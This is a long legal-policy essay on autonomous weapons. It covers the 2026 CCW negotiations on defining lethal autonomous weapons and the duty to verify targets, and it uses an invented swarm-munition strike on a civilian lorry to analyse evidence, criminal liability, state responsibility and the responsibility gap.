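Sari makes three objections in a Lieber Institute article. The first is that technical tasks and legal judgements overlap. The ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but a weapon that collects sensor data and matches it to a profile already does part of what Article 57 requires of the attacker.

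His second objection is that verification applies to a specific object, and the officer does not yet have one when launching a search. The officer can decide that air-defence vehicles are lawful targets but cannot confirm that an undiscovered vehicle is one. The duty to verify therefore continues after launch, as do the duties that depend on it, such as weighing the harm to civilians near the target.

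The third is that the ICRC's own principles support the same conclusion. The ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, because attackers must keep checking what a proposed target is. It also wants attackers to gather information during the attack where feasible. If the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, as the ICRC holds, then a weapon that selects its own targets has to gather and assess information itself after activation.

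Sari concludes that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if a person had to make every legal determination before activation. Some commentators accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it favors restricting many of these weapons without banning them.

The ICRC's best answer is that a person can approve a rule without seeing every object it will apply to. An officer can judge that any vehicle in a closed desert zone that transmits a certain radar signal within the next ten minutes will be a lawful target. The machine then looks for the signal, but the legal judgement remains the officer's. This works only if the signal reliably identifies lawful targets, which is a good reason for the ICRC's limits. At the September talks, its delegate said that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on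 Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one session, records the delegate as saying that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

But an advance judgement can go out of date. If a bus enters the desert zone after five minutes, the officer could not have taken it into account when making the decision. The ICRC would rely on a supervisor to intervene, but jamming may prevent that.

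An advantage of Sari's view is that people's duties continue after the weapon is launched. An officer could not answer a complaint about the bus by saying that the zone was empty at launch. The law still places its duties on people, so his view does not turn the munition into a legal person. People may delegate a task only if they can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for what it did.

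The weakness of Sari's approach is that a machine can carry out its part without anyone having made a sound judgement. If the software scores a tractor at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, the munition has gathered information, assessed it and singled out the tractor. Whether the people behind the attack did everything feasible depends on how they chose and tested the profile, and on whether they should have sent the swarm to a place with tractors. The approach needs standards for this, and Sari says that states still have to turn general principles into concrete performance requirements.

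The two positions would often lead to the same decision. Both could allow Harpy to be used against radars in an empty area, and there are reasons under both to reject searching the busy valley with the software in the example. But if recognition software became much more reliable, Sari would let people delegate more tasks to machines, whereas the ICRC would still require a human judgement covering every possible strike.

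### Three ways to handle decisions after launch

According to Sari, designers have three options if some duties can be met only after launch. The system can return control to a person before each attack and provide the sensor information needed for a legal assessment. It can make the assessment itself, or it can break off whenever an attack would require a judgement beyond its abilities.

He considers the first option "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. That objection is fair for a massed assault or incoming missiles, but too sweeping for a search that finds three vehicles. In the earlier example, a supervisor could spend 20 seconds of each minute on each vehicle, provided the software recognised duplicate proposals and the link held.

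The second option would require software to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Sari notes wide agreement that current systems can't make such judgements. The commander's value of 10 for A doesn't solve the problem, because it ranks A against B and C and wasn't meant as a measure of how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

The third option is the least technically demanding but rules out the most attacks. The munition would have to abort any attack expected to damage a civilian house, even an empty one, because such damage also requires a proportionality assessment. An enemy could protect most of its vehicles by parking them beside houses. The rule also requires the munition to detect houses, which software that recognises only military vehicles cannot do.

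If one unit in a swarm calls off an attack, the others have to call it off too. If munition 2 turns away from target A because of a bus, A may appear unassigned, and the next auction could send munition 4. Munition 4 may not detect the bus if it approaches from another side.

### "Specific group of targets"

The September talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The June 2026 draft described these systems as combinations of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening.

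Sari recounts that the Group dropped the verb "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. He would remove it again, because people and machines both contribute to identifying a target, and selecting a target already includes identifying it.

A subparagraph of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) still classed a system as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. In March 2026 the drafters added a sentence that excluded systems when people choose the specific target. By June, Sari reports, the exclusion covered a "specific target or group of targets" that people had determined.

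This exclusion makes sense for a missile fired at one known radar, because the missile only has to reach a target that someone has already selected. It is less obvious that it makes sense for a group of targets, because if "air-defence vehicles in the valley" counted as a group, almost any search could fall outside the definition.

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested writing "specific group of targets", but Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript of that session, Bangladesh's delegate explained that the Chair's version could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. With "group of specific targets", a person would have had to determine each one. For the air-defence unit at the crossroads, the Chair's wording would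 require a person to have identified the unit, while the other wording would require a person to have identified A, B and C.

Spain thought the extra word added nothing, since "specific" already applied to both the group and the single target. South Korea was willing to accept the Chair's text if the delegations recorded a common understanding of what it meant, and they eventually did.

Brazil and Ireland had a different concern about the exclusion. Ireland argued that the longer a system operates, and the larger the area it covers, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. An officer may identify an air-defence unit at the crossroads at noon, but by one o'clock some vehicles may have left and an ambulance may have arrived. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined when and in what circumstances the attack would take place.

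The Chair put the words "and the moment of engagement" on the screen, and delegates debated them the next morning, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel objected that the definition should depend on who determines the target, not when the weapon carries out that decision. China pointed out that some weapons have reacted passively to their targets since the First World War. Their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance, so the new words would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead, and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of a future attack, because the weather and the enemy may change them, and proposed that people should take the anticipated circumstances into account.

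Singapore's point is sound, but its solution requires less of the attacker than Brazil wanted. An officer could consider the expected traffic at noon and still authorise an attack that ends hours later. A maximum time between a person's last look and the strike would address the problem more directly, though states would have to agree on the limit, which would differ between a desert and a town.

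Before the Group adopted its report, the Chair read out the understanding of "specific group of targets" it had worked from. According to a machine-made, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said the phrase means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The exclusion does not apply if people name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack.

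So the wording Bangladesh criticised remained, with an explanation that rules out its broadest reading. The explanation specifies who must determine the group, but it doesn't require anyone to examine each member, and it doesn't mention how long ago the person decided.

### The American directive

US policy already uses a similar phrase. Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Sari quotes the January 2023 version. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update, so anyone relying on the wording should check which version is in force.

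"Specific target groups" leaves the same gap as the Chair's phrase. An operator who selects an air-defence unit has selected a group, even if software then decides which vehicles belong to it.

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to what the weapon is "intended" to do. The Chair recorded that the Group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the Group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or primary function. Suppose a munition can search for targets by itself, but its makers intend it to attack only those an operator has selected. That intent supports calling it "semi-autonomous" under the directive. Under the Group's text, it has the capability that defines LAWS, so whether it counts as LAWS depends on the exclusion.

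In February 2021 the Golden Horde bombs apparently found a target themselves, and in May a ground station sent them one, though their capability was much the same both times. The Chair said that the main definition and its subparagraphs form a single package, which suggests that such a weapon counts as autonomous unless people have determined the target for that attack. If that is right, whether the same weapon counts as autonomous can change from one attack to the next.

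### Applying the definition to the five orders

In the table, the swarm can attack without further approval, and "outside" means outside the definition of LAWS.

| Kind of order | With the Chair's explanation | With "group of specific targets" | What software must still confirm about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named target for each unit | Outside | Outside | That the object ahead is the named target |
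| A list of named targets | Outside, on the most natural reading | Outside | That each object ahead is on the list |
| A formation the officer has identified | Outside | Inside, unless people have determined each target | Which vehicles belong to the formation |
| A target class within an area and a time | Inside | Inside | That each object belongs to the class |
| A desired effect | Inside | Inside | What kind of object it may attack, and that each object is of that kind |

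The second row is less certain than it looks. In the same United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate took "a specific group" to mean targets with a common identity in space and time, such as a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. On that reading, three individually chosen targets in different parts of the battlefield would not form a specific group, and a swarm sent to attack them would count as LAWS. That would be odd, because people would have looked at each of those targets but perhaps not at every tank in the convoy. The Chair's later explanation does not require the targets to be close together, so an officer who lists A, B and C has probably determined a specific group.

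A swarm that only divides a formation chosen by people therefore falls outside the definition. For verification, it matters what "only divides" means. If the officer has examined vehicles A, B and C and concluded that they make up the whole formation, the swarm decides which munition goes to which vehicle without changing the list of targets. People have then done all the verification they can before launch, and the software has to find the same three vehicles again.

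If the officer knows from radio traffic that an air-defence unit is at the crossroads but has not seen its vehicles, the software also determines which vehicles belong to the unit. It could put the ambulance and the farmer's lorry beside A on the list. The Chair's explanation still appears to exclude this attack from the definition because the officer identified the formation, but the software singles out every vehicle in it, much as it would in a search of the valley.

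Such an attack isn't lawful just because it falls outside the definition. Denmark reminded the Group that the law of war applies regardless of the definition. New Zealand wanted delegations to understand the exclusion narrowly and, according to the United Nations transcript, warned against reading it as an exemption from other relevant safeguards. A lawyer who reads that a swarm "is not a LAWS" should still ask who checked each vehicle.

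Approval during the attack can also change the result. If a supervisor examines the image of B and confirms it as the target, a person has determined the specific target. If the supervisor has 2.5 seconds and approves everything, the contribution is nominal. Sari reports a concern that nominal contributions could defeat the definition, and the number of clicks in the log would not show whether the supervisor had examined the image.

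An order for an effect, such as keeping the valley safe for helicopters, leaves the most for the software to decide. It might attack a radar vehicle, which is a military objective by nature, or a power station, which becomes one only through its use or purpose and in particular circumstances. The software could then be determining whether something is a military objective as well as selecting the particular object to attack. Even Harpy does not make that legal determination, because people have decided beforehand that it may attack hostile radars.

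### Control and human judgment

According to the Chair's presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the adopted report also requires "control and human judgment" in the use of such weapons to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. It specifies how people exercise this control and judgment, affirms existing prohibitions, and lists measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life. Legal advisers can find the exact wording in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

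Earlier drafts had required "human judgement and control", and states argued about the order of the words. Israel thought people were likely to read the older phrase as a demand for continuous human control. It told the United Nations session on the subject that people can exercise judgement through the design, the settings, the plan and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human control is only one of the kinds of control an armed force may need. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both "judgement" and "control".

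In the new phrase, "human" appears only before "judgment", so a boundary that the munition enforces by itself could count as control, as long as a person judged the boundary suitable. That is reasonable for a boundary, which software can enforce without contact with an operator, but less reassuring for a rule against attacking civilians, because the munition can't check whether it is following the rule.

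Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this amounts to constant control, contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible when air defences have only seconds to react. An army could meet such a requirement more easily in a slow search than against incoming missiles, so a single rule for both would either hamper air defence or require too little human involvement in the search.

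Delegations also disagreed about how binding the listed measures should be. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, whereas the ICRC considered all of them necessary, even if the details vary. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional.

Negotiators had removed some limits before the final session. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked them to restore a rule restricting LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Its example was a civilian bus, which may be a military objective while it carries soldiers but may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wanted a ban on LAWS that target people, which the July draft did not contain.

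During the session, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the Group to reinstate a reference to the number of engagements. A limit on that number would matter a great deal for swarms, because 40 munitions limited only by area and time can make 40 attacks. If an officer authorises only three attacks in the valley, the officer can be wrong at most three times. As with other limits that depend on information about the whole group, the munitions could exceed this one if their network split, unless each had its own share of the authorised attacks.

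After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, without specifying which ones. It still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that sentences with "must" apply to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. It also did not accept that those sentences reflect settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of which treaties they had joined.

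Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no new standard and do not require constant direct control. It understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Dividing targets among a swarm in flight could be one such function, depending on what the parameters allow. Turkey also said that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

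These statements limit how far an investigator can rely on the report. It is useful evidence of what states could agree on, but an attack that breaches it is not automatically unlawful. To establish that an attack was unlawful, the investigator has to show that it violated a rule that binds the state concerned, such as Article 57 for parties to the Protocol. Sari also treats the duty to verify as customary law, and Turkey's reservation about the text's other formulations does not by itself refute that.

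### The mandate of November 2026

The Chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, but *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement of 128 countries to Saturday. The difference probably arose because the Chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

The report recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, but it did not commit states to negotiate a new treaty. On 21 November 2026, states agreed on a two-year mandate.

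The ICRC had urged states to use the text to start negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the remaining disputes.

Russia took the opposite view at the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The United States had focused on the wording during the September sessions. Besides "timing of attack", it proposed a change to the paragraph on applicable law. Canada supported the change, and Britain found it consistent with the Convention.

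The Convention's members decide by consensus, so 70 willing states cannot impose negotiations on those that refuse. An officer who sends a swarm into the valley during the next two years must still follow the existing law of war, including the duty to verify, whether or not the swarm counts as a LAWS.

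## Assigning responsibility after a wrong strike

At noon an officer orders a strike with four munitions on the air-defence unit at the crossroads. The officer has seen vehicles A, B and C in a drone image that is ten minutes old. An operator launches the munitions and watches them on a screen. Less than nine minutes later, one of the munitions kills a lorry driver.

| Time | What happens in this invented case |
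|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The munitions take off and agree that 1 and 2 will attack A, 3 will attack B and 4 will attack C. |
| 12:06:00 | A civilian lorry with a crane behind its cab stops beside B. |
| 12:08:00 | Defenders shoot down munition 3. |
| 12:08:05 | Munition 1 takes the lorry for a missile launcher and scores it 0.93. Munition 4, looking from the side, scores it 0.71. A hill hides it from munition 2. |
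| 12:08:10 | The munitions divide the targets again. Munition 1 takes A, munition 2 the lorry and munition 4 vehicle B. |
| 12:08:12 | The operator's screen shows a new "launcher" and allows 20 seconds for a veto. |
| 12:08:17 | Jamming cuts the operator's link, and the munitions continue by default. |
| 12:08:45 | Munition 2 hits the lorry. |

To avoid constant switching, these munitions update their target list only when a munition drops out. An object joins the list if any munition scores it above 0.9, and the staff have preset the value of a launcher at 7. A first attack on the lorry therefore adds 4.2 to the expected total, less than the 6.0 at A but more than the 3.6 at B or the 3.0 at C. With three munitions left, the software does this arithmetic correctly, drops C and attacks the lorry.

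### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The order and the settings made from it | Whether the officer's words let the lorry in, or somebody's translation of them did |
| The software version and target profile | Whether the munitions flew with the version the army had tested |
| Each munition's bids and its list of winners | Why munition 2 went to the lorry and nothing went to C |
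| Sensor images and scores | What munition 1 detected, and whether munition 2 ever examined the lorry itself |
| Messages, with times of sending and receipt | What information each munition had when it bid |
| Link status and the operator's screen | What the operator saw, for how long, and whether a veto could still have arrived |

A log of the operator's clicks would show "no veto" whether the operator had studied the lorry for 20 seconds and agreed with the software, or had seen a symbol for five seconds before the link failed.

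With complete records, engineers can rerun the software on the same data and check that it again sends munition 2 to the lorry. They can then change one thing at a time to see whether the assignment changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.9 | The lorry never joins the list |
| Two munitions have to accept each object | Munition 4's score of 0.71 keeps the lorry off the list |
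| A preset value of 4 for launchers instead of 7 | The three munitions go to A, B and C |
| Munitions turn back if they lose contact before a person approves a new target | Munition 2 turns away |
| Munition 3 survives | The munitions keep their first division, and none attacks the lorry |

The driver lives in every row, so the strike had at least five causes, but that does not make five people guilty. The defenders who shot down munition 3 did not wrong the driver, and a threshold of 0.95 might have let real launchers escape. The investigator still has to ask which choices a careful person would have made differently with the information available at the time.

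### Records that disagree or no longer exist

The best evidence of what munition 2 detected in its last seconds was in its memory, which the explosion destroyed. The strikes by munitions 1 and 4 destroyed their memories too, and munition 3 lies in pieces on enemy ground. An airliner's flight recorder survives a crash inside a heavy casing, but a small munition has little room for one, and its recorder would sit beside an explosive charge. The army may also prefer not to leave data that the enemy could read.

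The records the munitions transmitted before impact can contradict each other even if nobody has tampered with them. Suppose munition 4 misses the last message of the auction. Its list still shows munition 2 attacking A, while munition 2's own list shows it attacking the lorry. Each list accurately records what that munition received.

The munitions' clocks may also disagree. Munition 1's log may show that it sent its report about the lorry at 12:08:05, while munition 2's log records the report arriving at 12:08:03. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so the two clocks differ by at least two seconds. Investigators can still work out part of the sequence by following the messages, a method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1978. Munition 1 sent the report before munition 2 received it, and munition 2 bid for the lorry after that, whatever the clocks show. If no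 chain of messages links two events, this method can't put them in order.

Designers can save much of the evidence by having each munition send copies of its records to the others and to a drone that stays out of the attack. A record of bids and winners might take up 200 bytes, which a slow link of 10,000 bits per second carries in 0.16 seconds. A 50-kilobyte image would need 40 seconds, but only 35 seconds passed between the new division of targets and the impact. A 5-kilobyte image cropped to the lorry would take four seconds and might show the crane. However, extra transmissions can help the enemy find the munitions, and jamming may block the signal. A drone that films the crossroads and carries the footage back avoids both problems, provided it survives.

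Other measures cost less. The army can lock the order, the settings and the software version before launch so that nobody can alter them afterwards. It can record the operator's screen and number the messages so that missing ones can be spotted. It can also give the files to someone outside the unit that carried out the strike.

At the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, delegations argued about whether such systems must be "traceable". Britain said the term generally refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind a system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person, according to a United Nations transcript. Pakistan told the meeting that nobody can establish individual accountability after the event unless designers have built in traceability and explainability. The lorry case needs both kinds of tracing. The investigator can use the bids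 to find the value of 7, but needs a separate record of who chose each setting, and on what advice, to trace that value to a person.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Under its general rule on intent and knowledge, a person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the Court have generally held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, does not meet this test. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia instead held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones, but not merely negligent ones.

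The operator in the lorry case probably committed no war crime. Somebody who honestly mistakes a lorry for a launcher does not intend to attack a civilian, and this operator had five seconds to stop the strike and a misleading label to go by. That could change if the operator recognised that the target was a lorry and let the countdown run. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that failing to stop an attack amounts to directing it, and the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission. If the system had required approval, the prosecutor could point to the operator's act of approving the strike. Many countries' military law also punishes negligence, so a court martial could convict a careless operator even if the strike was not a war crime.

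The officer is responsible for the order. If the officer had read in a test report that the software mistakes lorries with cranes for launchers, and knew that such lorries used the crossroads every day, sending the swarm anyway could be reckless, and therefore criminal under the tribunal's approach. Under the Court's stricter rule, a prosecutor would probably have to show near-certainty that the swarm would strike a civilian. If the army never passed the report on, the officer was not aware of the risk, and the investigator should find out who withheld it.

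Criminal responsibility for a wrong strike can depend on what the commander believed. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two fuel lorries that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. The strike killed many civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had believed only insurgents were present.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute offers a second way to convict a military commander. It applies when forces commit crimes because their commander failed to control them properly. The prosecution must show that the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or refer them for investigation.

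"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but Article 28 requires somebody under the commander's control to have committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one, because the Court tries only human beings. If the operator committed no crime, the officer can't be guilty under Article 28 either. Oddly, a commander who carelessly overlooked the warning signs could go to prison if soldiers had deliberately shot the driver, but the Article doesn't cover the same carelessness about a munition. Reports of earlier wrong strikes would still matter, because an officer who has read them will find it harder to deny knowing the risk next time.

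### The approving authority and the developer

Some of the decisions that led to the driver's death may be years old. For example, a board at the defence ministry might have approved the swarm for service with a threshold of 0.9. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon's use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, so a poor review does not by itself make a board member a criminal.

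A case against someone else can still depend on the board's records. If the board approved the swarm only for areas without civilian traffic, the officer who sent it to a busy crossroads broke that limit. If board members removed the limit after reading about the lorries in the test report, they may themselves have been reckless, although a prosecutor would have to link their decision to a particular attack.

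An update may also have changed the software after the board approved it. The December 2025 draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS called for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said this was unnecessary because the ordinary duty of legal review already covers such modifications. Without such a rule, an army and a manufacturer could each assume that the other had checked the new version.

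Under the Rome Statute, a developer is guilty of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier to commit. An engineer who trained the profile on too few pictures of lorries had no such purpose, and the strike may not have been a crime. It would be different for an engineer who deliberately programmed the munitions to attack civilians.

The driver's family could try to sue the company for a defective product. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies protects a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A company that hid its test results would lose that protection, but the family would need the results to prove it. Another United Nations transcript records that Turkey, when it joined the Geneva consensus,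 stated that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. An army can avoid part of the problem by requiring access to these materials in the purchase contract, at least for its own investigators.

### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches one of its international obligations. The attack easily meets the first condition, even though software chose the lorry. Members of the state's armed forces ordered and launched the attack, and under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of those members.

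The second half is harder. Nobody has to prove that the state intended to kill the driver, but the state only had to do what was feasible to verify its targets. The family's lawyers would point to the ten-minute-old image, the rule that let one munition's score add a target, and the default of continuing after losing contact. The state might reply that clouds prevented a newer image and that the air-defence unit was about to shoot at its helicopters. If the state had taken every feasible precaution, the mistake would not necessarily be a breach, and the state might owe the family nothing.

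A victim's family may have a good legal argument but no court that will hear it. International law gives individuals few ways to sue a state for violations of the law of war, and foreign courts often grant states immunity. After the Kunduz strike, the German government made voluntary payments to families, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation in 2016.

### The responsibility gap

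The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for controlling it, or its manufacturer for building it badly. But Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither may be able to predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or control.

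Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame. The programmers can say they warned the army about the machine's limits, or that its later choices were not theirs. The commanding officer doesn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but can't bear full responsibility for what they do. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

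The responsibility-gap argument fits the recognition software in the lorry case better than it fits the auction. Anyone with the values and the chances of success can calculate that the lorry comes second in the auction, so the people who chose those numbers can't claim that the result was unpredictable. The recognition software is closer to Matthias's learning machine, because nobody wrote a rule that gives this lorry a score of 0.93.

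One reply is that whoever launches the weapon accepts the risk. An officer who fires artillery can't predict where every shell will land but is still responsible for firing into a town. Suppose tests show that the swarm hits a civilian vehicle in one out of 50 attacks at busy crossroads. An officer who orders 50 such attacks can't foresee which will go wrong but should expect one to. This argument is strong if the army has measured the error rate in similar places and told the officer, but weak if it has tested the swarm only on an empty range. It also supports moral responsibility better than criminal guilt, since a court may not treat a known risk of one in 50 as intent.

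Another reply is that the state remains liable even if no individual is. That can give the family money and an admission, which may matter more to them than a trial. But the state is liable only if it breached a duty, and its own army controls most of the evidence. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) a separate system of state accountability for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Such a system would largely fill the gap in compensation, but it would not satisfy Sparrow if he is right that a particular person must answer for the death.

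Defenders of autonomous weapons can also point out that gaps in responsibility exist in organisations made up entirely of people. In August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for hours, believing it carried a bomb, then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A military investigation attributed the strike to errors, confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished.

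This reply shows that removing the software would not close the gap, but the software may still widen it. Investigators in Kabul could ask people why they had believed the car was a threat, and an army can retrain or dismiss those people. In the lorry case, each person can truthfully say that somebody or something else identified the launcher. Most honest mistakes already go unpunished under international criminal law, and software can make honest mistakes account for more of an army's killing.

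### The nearest human

The opposite danger is that an army blames the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot switched off and left the pilots with unreliable speed readings. The pilots received much of the blame, although the automation had helped to create the situation they failed to handle.

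The operator at the crossroads is in a similar position. The screen had a veto option, nobody used it according to the log, and a press officer can truthfully announce that a human was supervising the attack. A fair investigator would establish how many of the 20 seconds the operator really had, how many other proposals were on the screen, and whether superiors discouraged vetoes. People also tend to accept a machine's advice when it is usually right, so the army that designed the job shares responsibility for inattention it could have foreseen.

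This doesn't excuse every operator. An operator who was looking at a phone despite having a clear picture of the lorry, a working link and enough time failed at a task a person could have done.

### Is a swarm harder than a single weapon?

If a single autonomous munition had searched the crossroads and hit the lorry, it would also have recognised and chosen the lorry itself. In the swarm, munition 1 recognised the lorry, all three surviving munitions took part in the auction, and munition 2 struck the lorry without having identified it. The outcome also depended on the loss of a fourth munition and could have changed if one message had arrived late. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct the exchange between the munitions with some of the records missing.

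On the other hand, a swarm can leave more evidence than a single munition, which may destroy its only record when it strikes. If munition 4 transmitted its score of 0.71, the investigator has a second assessment of the target. That score shows that the swarm had reason to doubt the target was a launcher and that its rules did not take this into account. The investigator can then ask who wrote the rule that one high score was enough.

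The legal tests hardly change when munitions divide targets among themselves. The same officer gave the order, the same operator watched, and the same state is responsible for what both of them did. As long as one army owns every munition and one company supplied the software, decentralised coordination mostly makes responsibility harder to prove rather than creating a new kind of responsibility.

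Responsibility is harder to assign when allies share a swarm. Suppose munition 1 belongs to one country and munition 2 to another. The first country identified the lorry but did not attack it, and the second attacked it based on the first's report. Each may have taken reasonable precautions, assuming the other had done its part. They may also have different legal duties, since some states have not joined Additional Protocol I. Allies can reduce this problem by agreeing before the operation on whose verification counts, who keeps the messages and who investigates.

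### What states wrote about responsibility

The responsibility section of the December 2025 draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS affirmed that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because they cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. The draft would require states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control, and said they should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. It would also require effective internal mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations.

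Stop Killer Robots supported most of this in March 2026. Its statement, *Box V* (2026), asked states to keep every element that helps ensure meaningful human control and to base a binding treaty on them. It stressed that chains of command must always be human and argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The operator's five seconds support that argument for the operator, but it goes too far for the state, which can be responsible for a badly prepared attack that nobody could control after launch.

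In September, Russia wanted to remove the part on investigations, calling it interference in states' internal affairs. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan answered that the word "internal" left each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Ukraine also considered this duty part of customary law.

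The next day the Chair presented a shorter paragraph to the United Nations meeting. He said it contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". It omitted the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action. Britain noticed that the sentence now seemed to lack an object and suggested the wording mechanisms "for addressing" incidents. Delegations then argued over the verb, according to a further United Nations transcript. Panama wanted to keep "must". The United States proposed "need to", because it did not think the paragraph reflected a current legal obligation, and Russia preferred "are encouraged to".

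According to the American delegate, they also debated whether "accountable" is another word for "responsible" or refers to holding people to account once they have broken a rule. The difference is large in the lorry case, where the officer is responsible in the sense of having ordered the attack but may be impossible to punish for it.

The same draft had dropped "explainable" from its list of qualities these systems should have. Israel and the United States wanted to delete the whole subparagraph, including "traceable", while Pakistan, Ireland and several others defended it. When the Chair presented the adopted report the following week, he listed measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects. His summary to the United Nations preparatory meeting did not mention investigations or traceability, and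 only the final report can show whether they were kept.

According to a commentary published by the Lieber Institute, the final report does little more than restate existing law. The two-year mandate of November 2026 could add to that law. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose the word "develop" after some objected to "negotiate", and that Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

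Stronger provisions might still not cover the strike on the lorry. Since the officer had identified the formation, this attack appears to fall outside the definition of LAWS, even though software added the lorry to the list. Rules that apply only to LAWS would then not require anyone to keep munition 1's image or munition 4's score. The driver's family would have to rely on the older duties to take precautions and to investigate, and on whatever records the army had chosen to keep.
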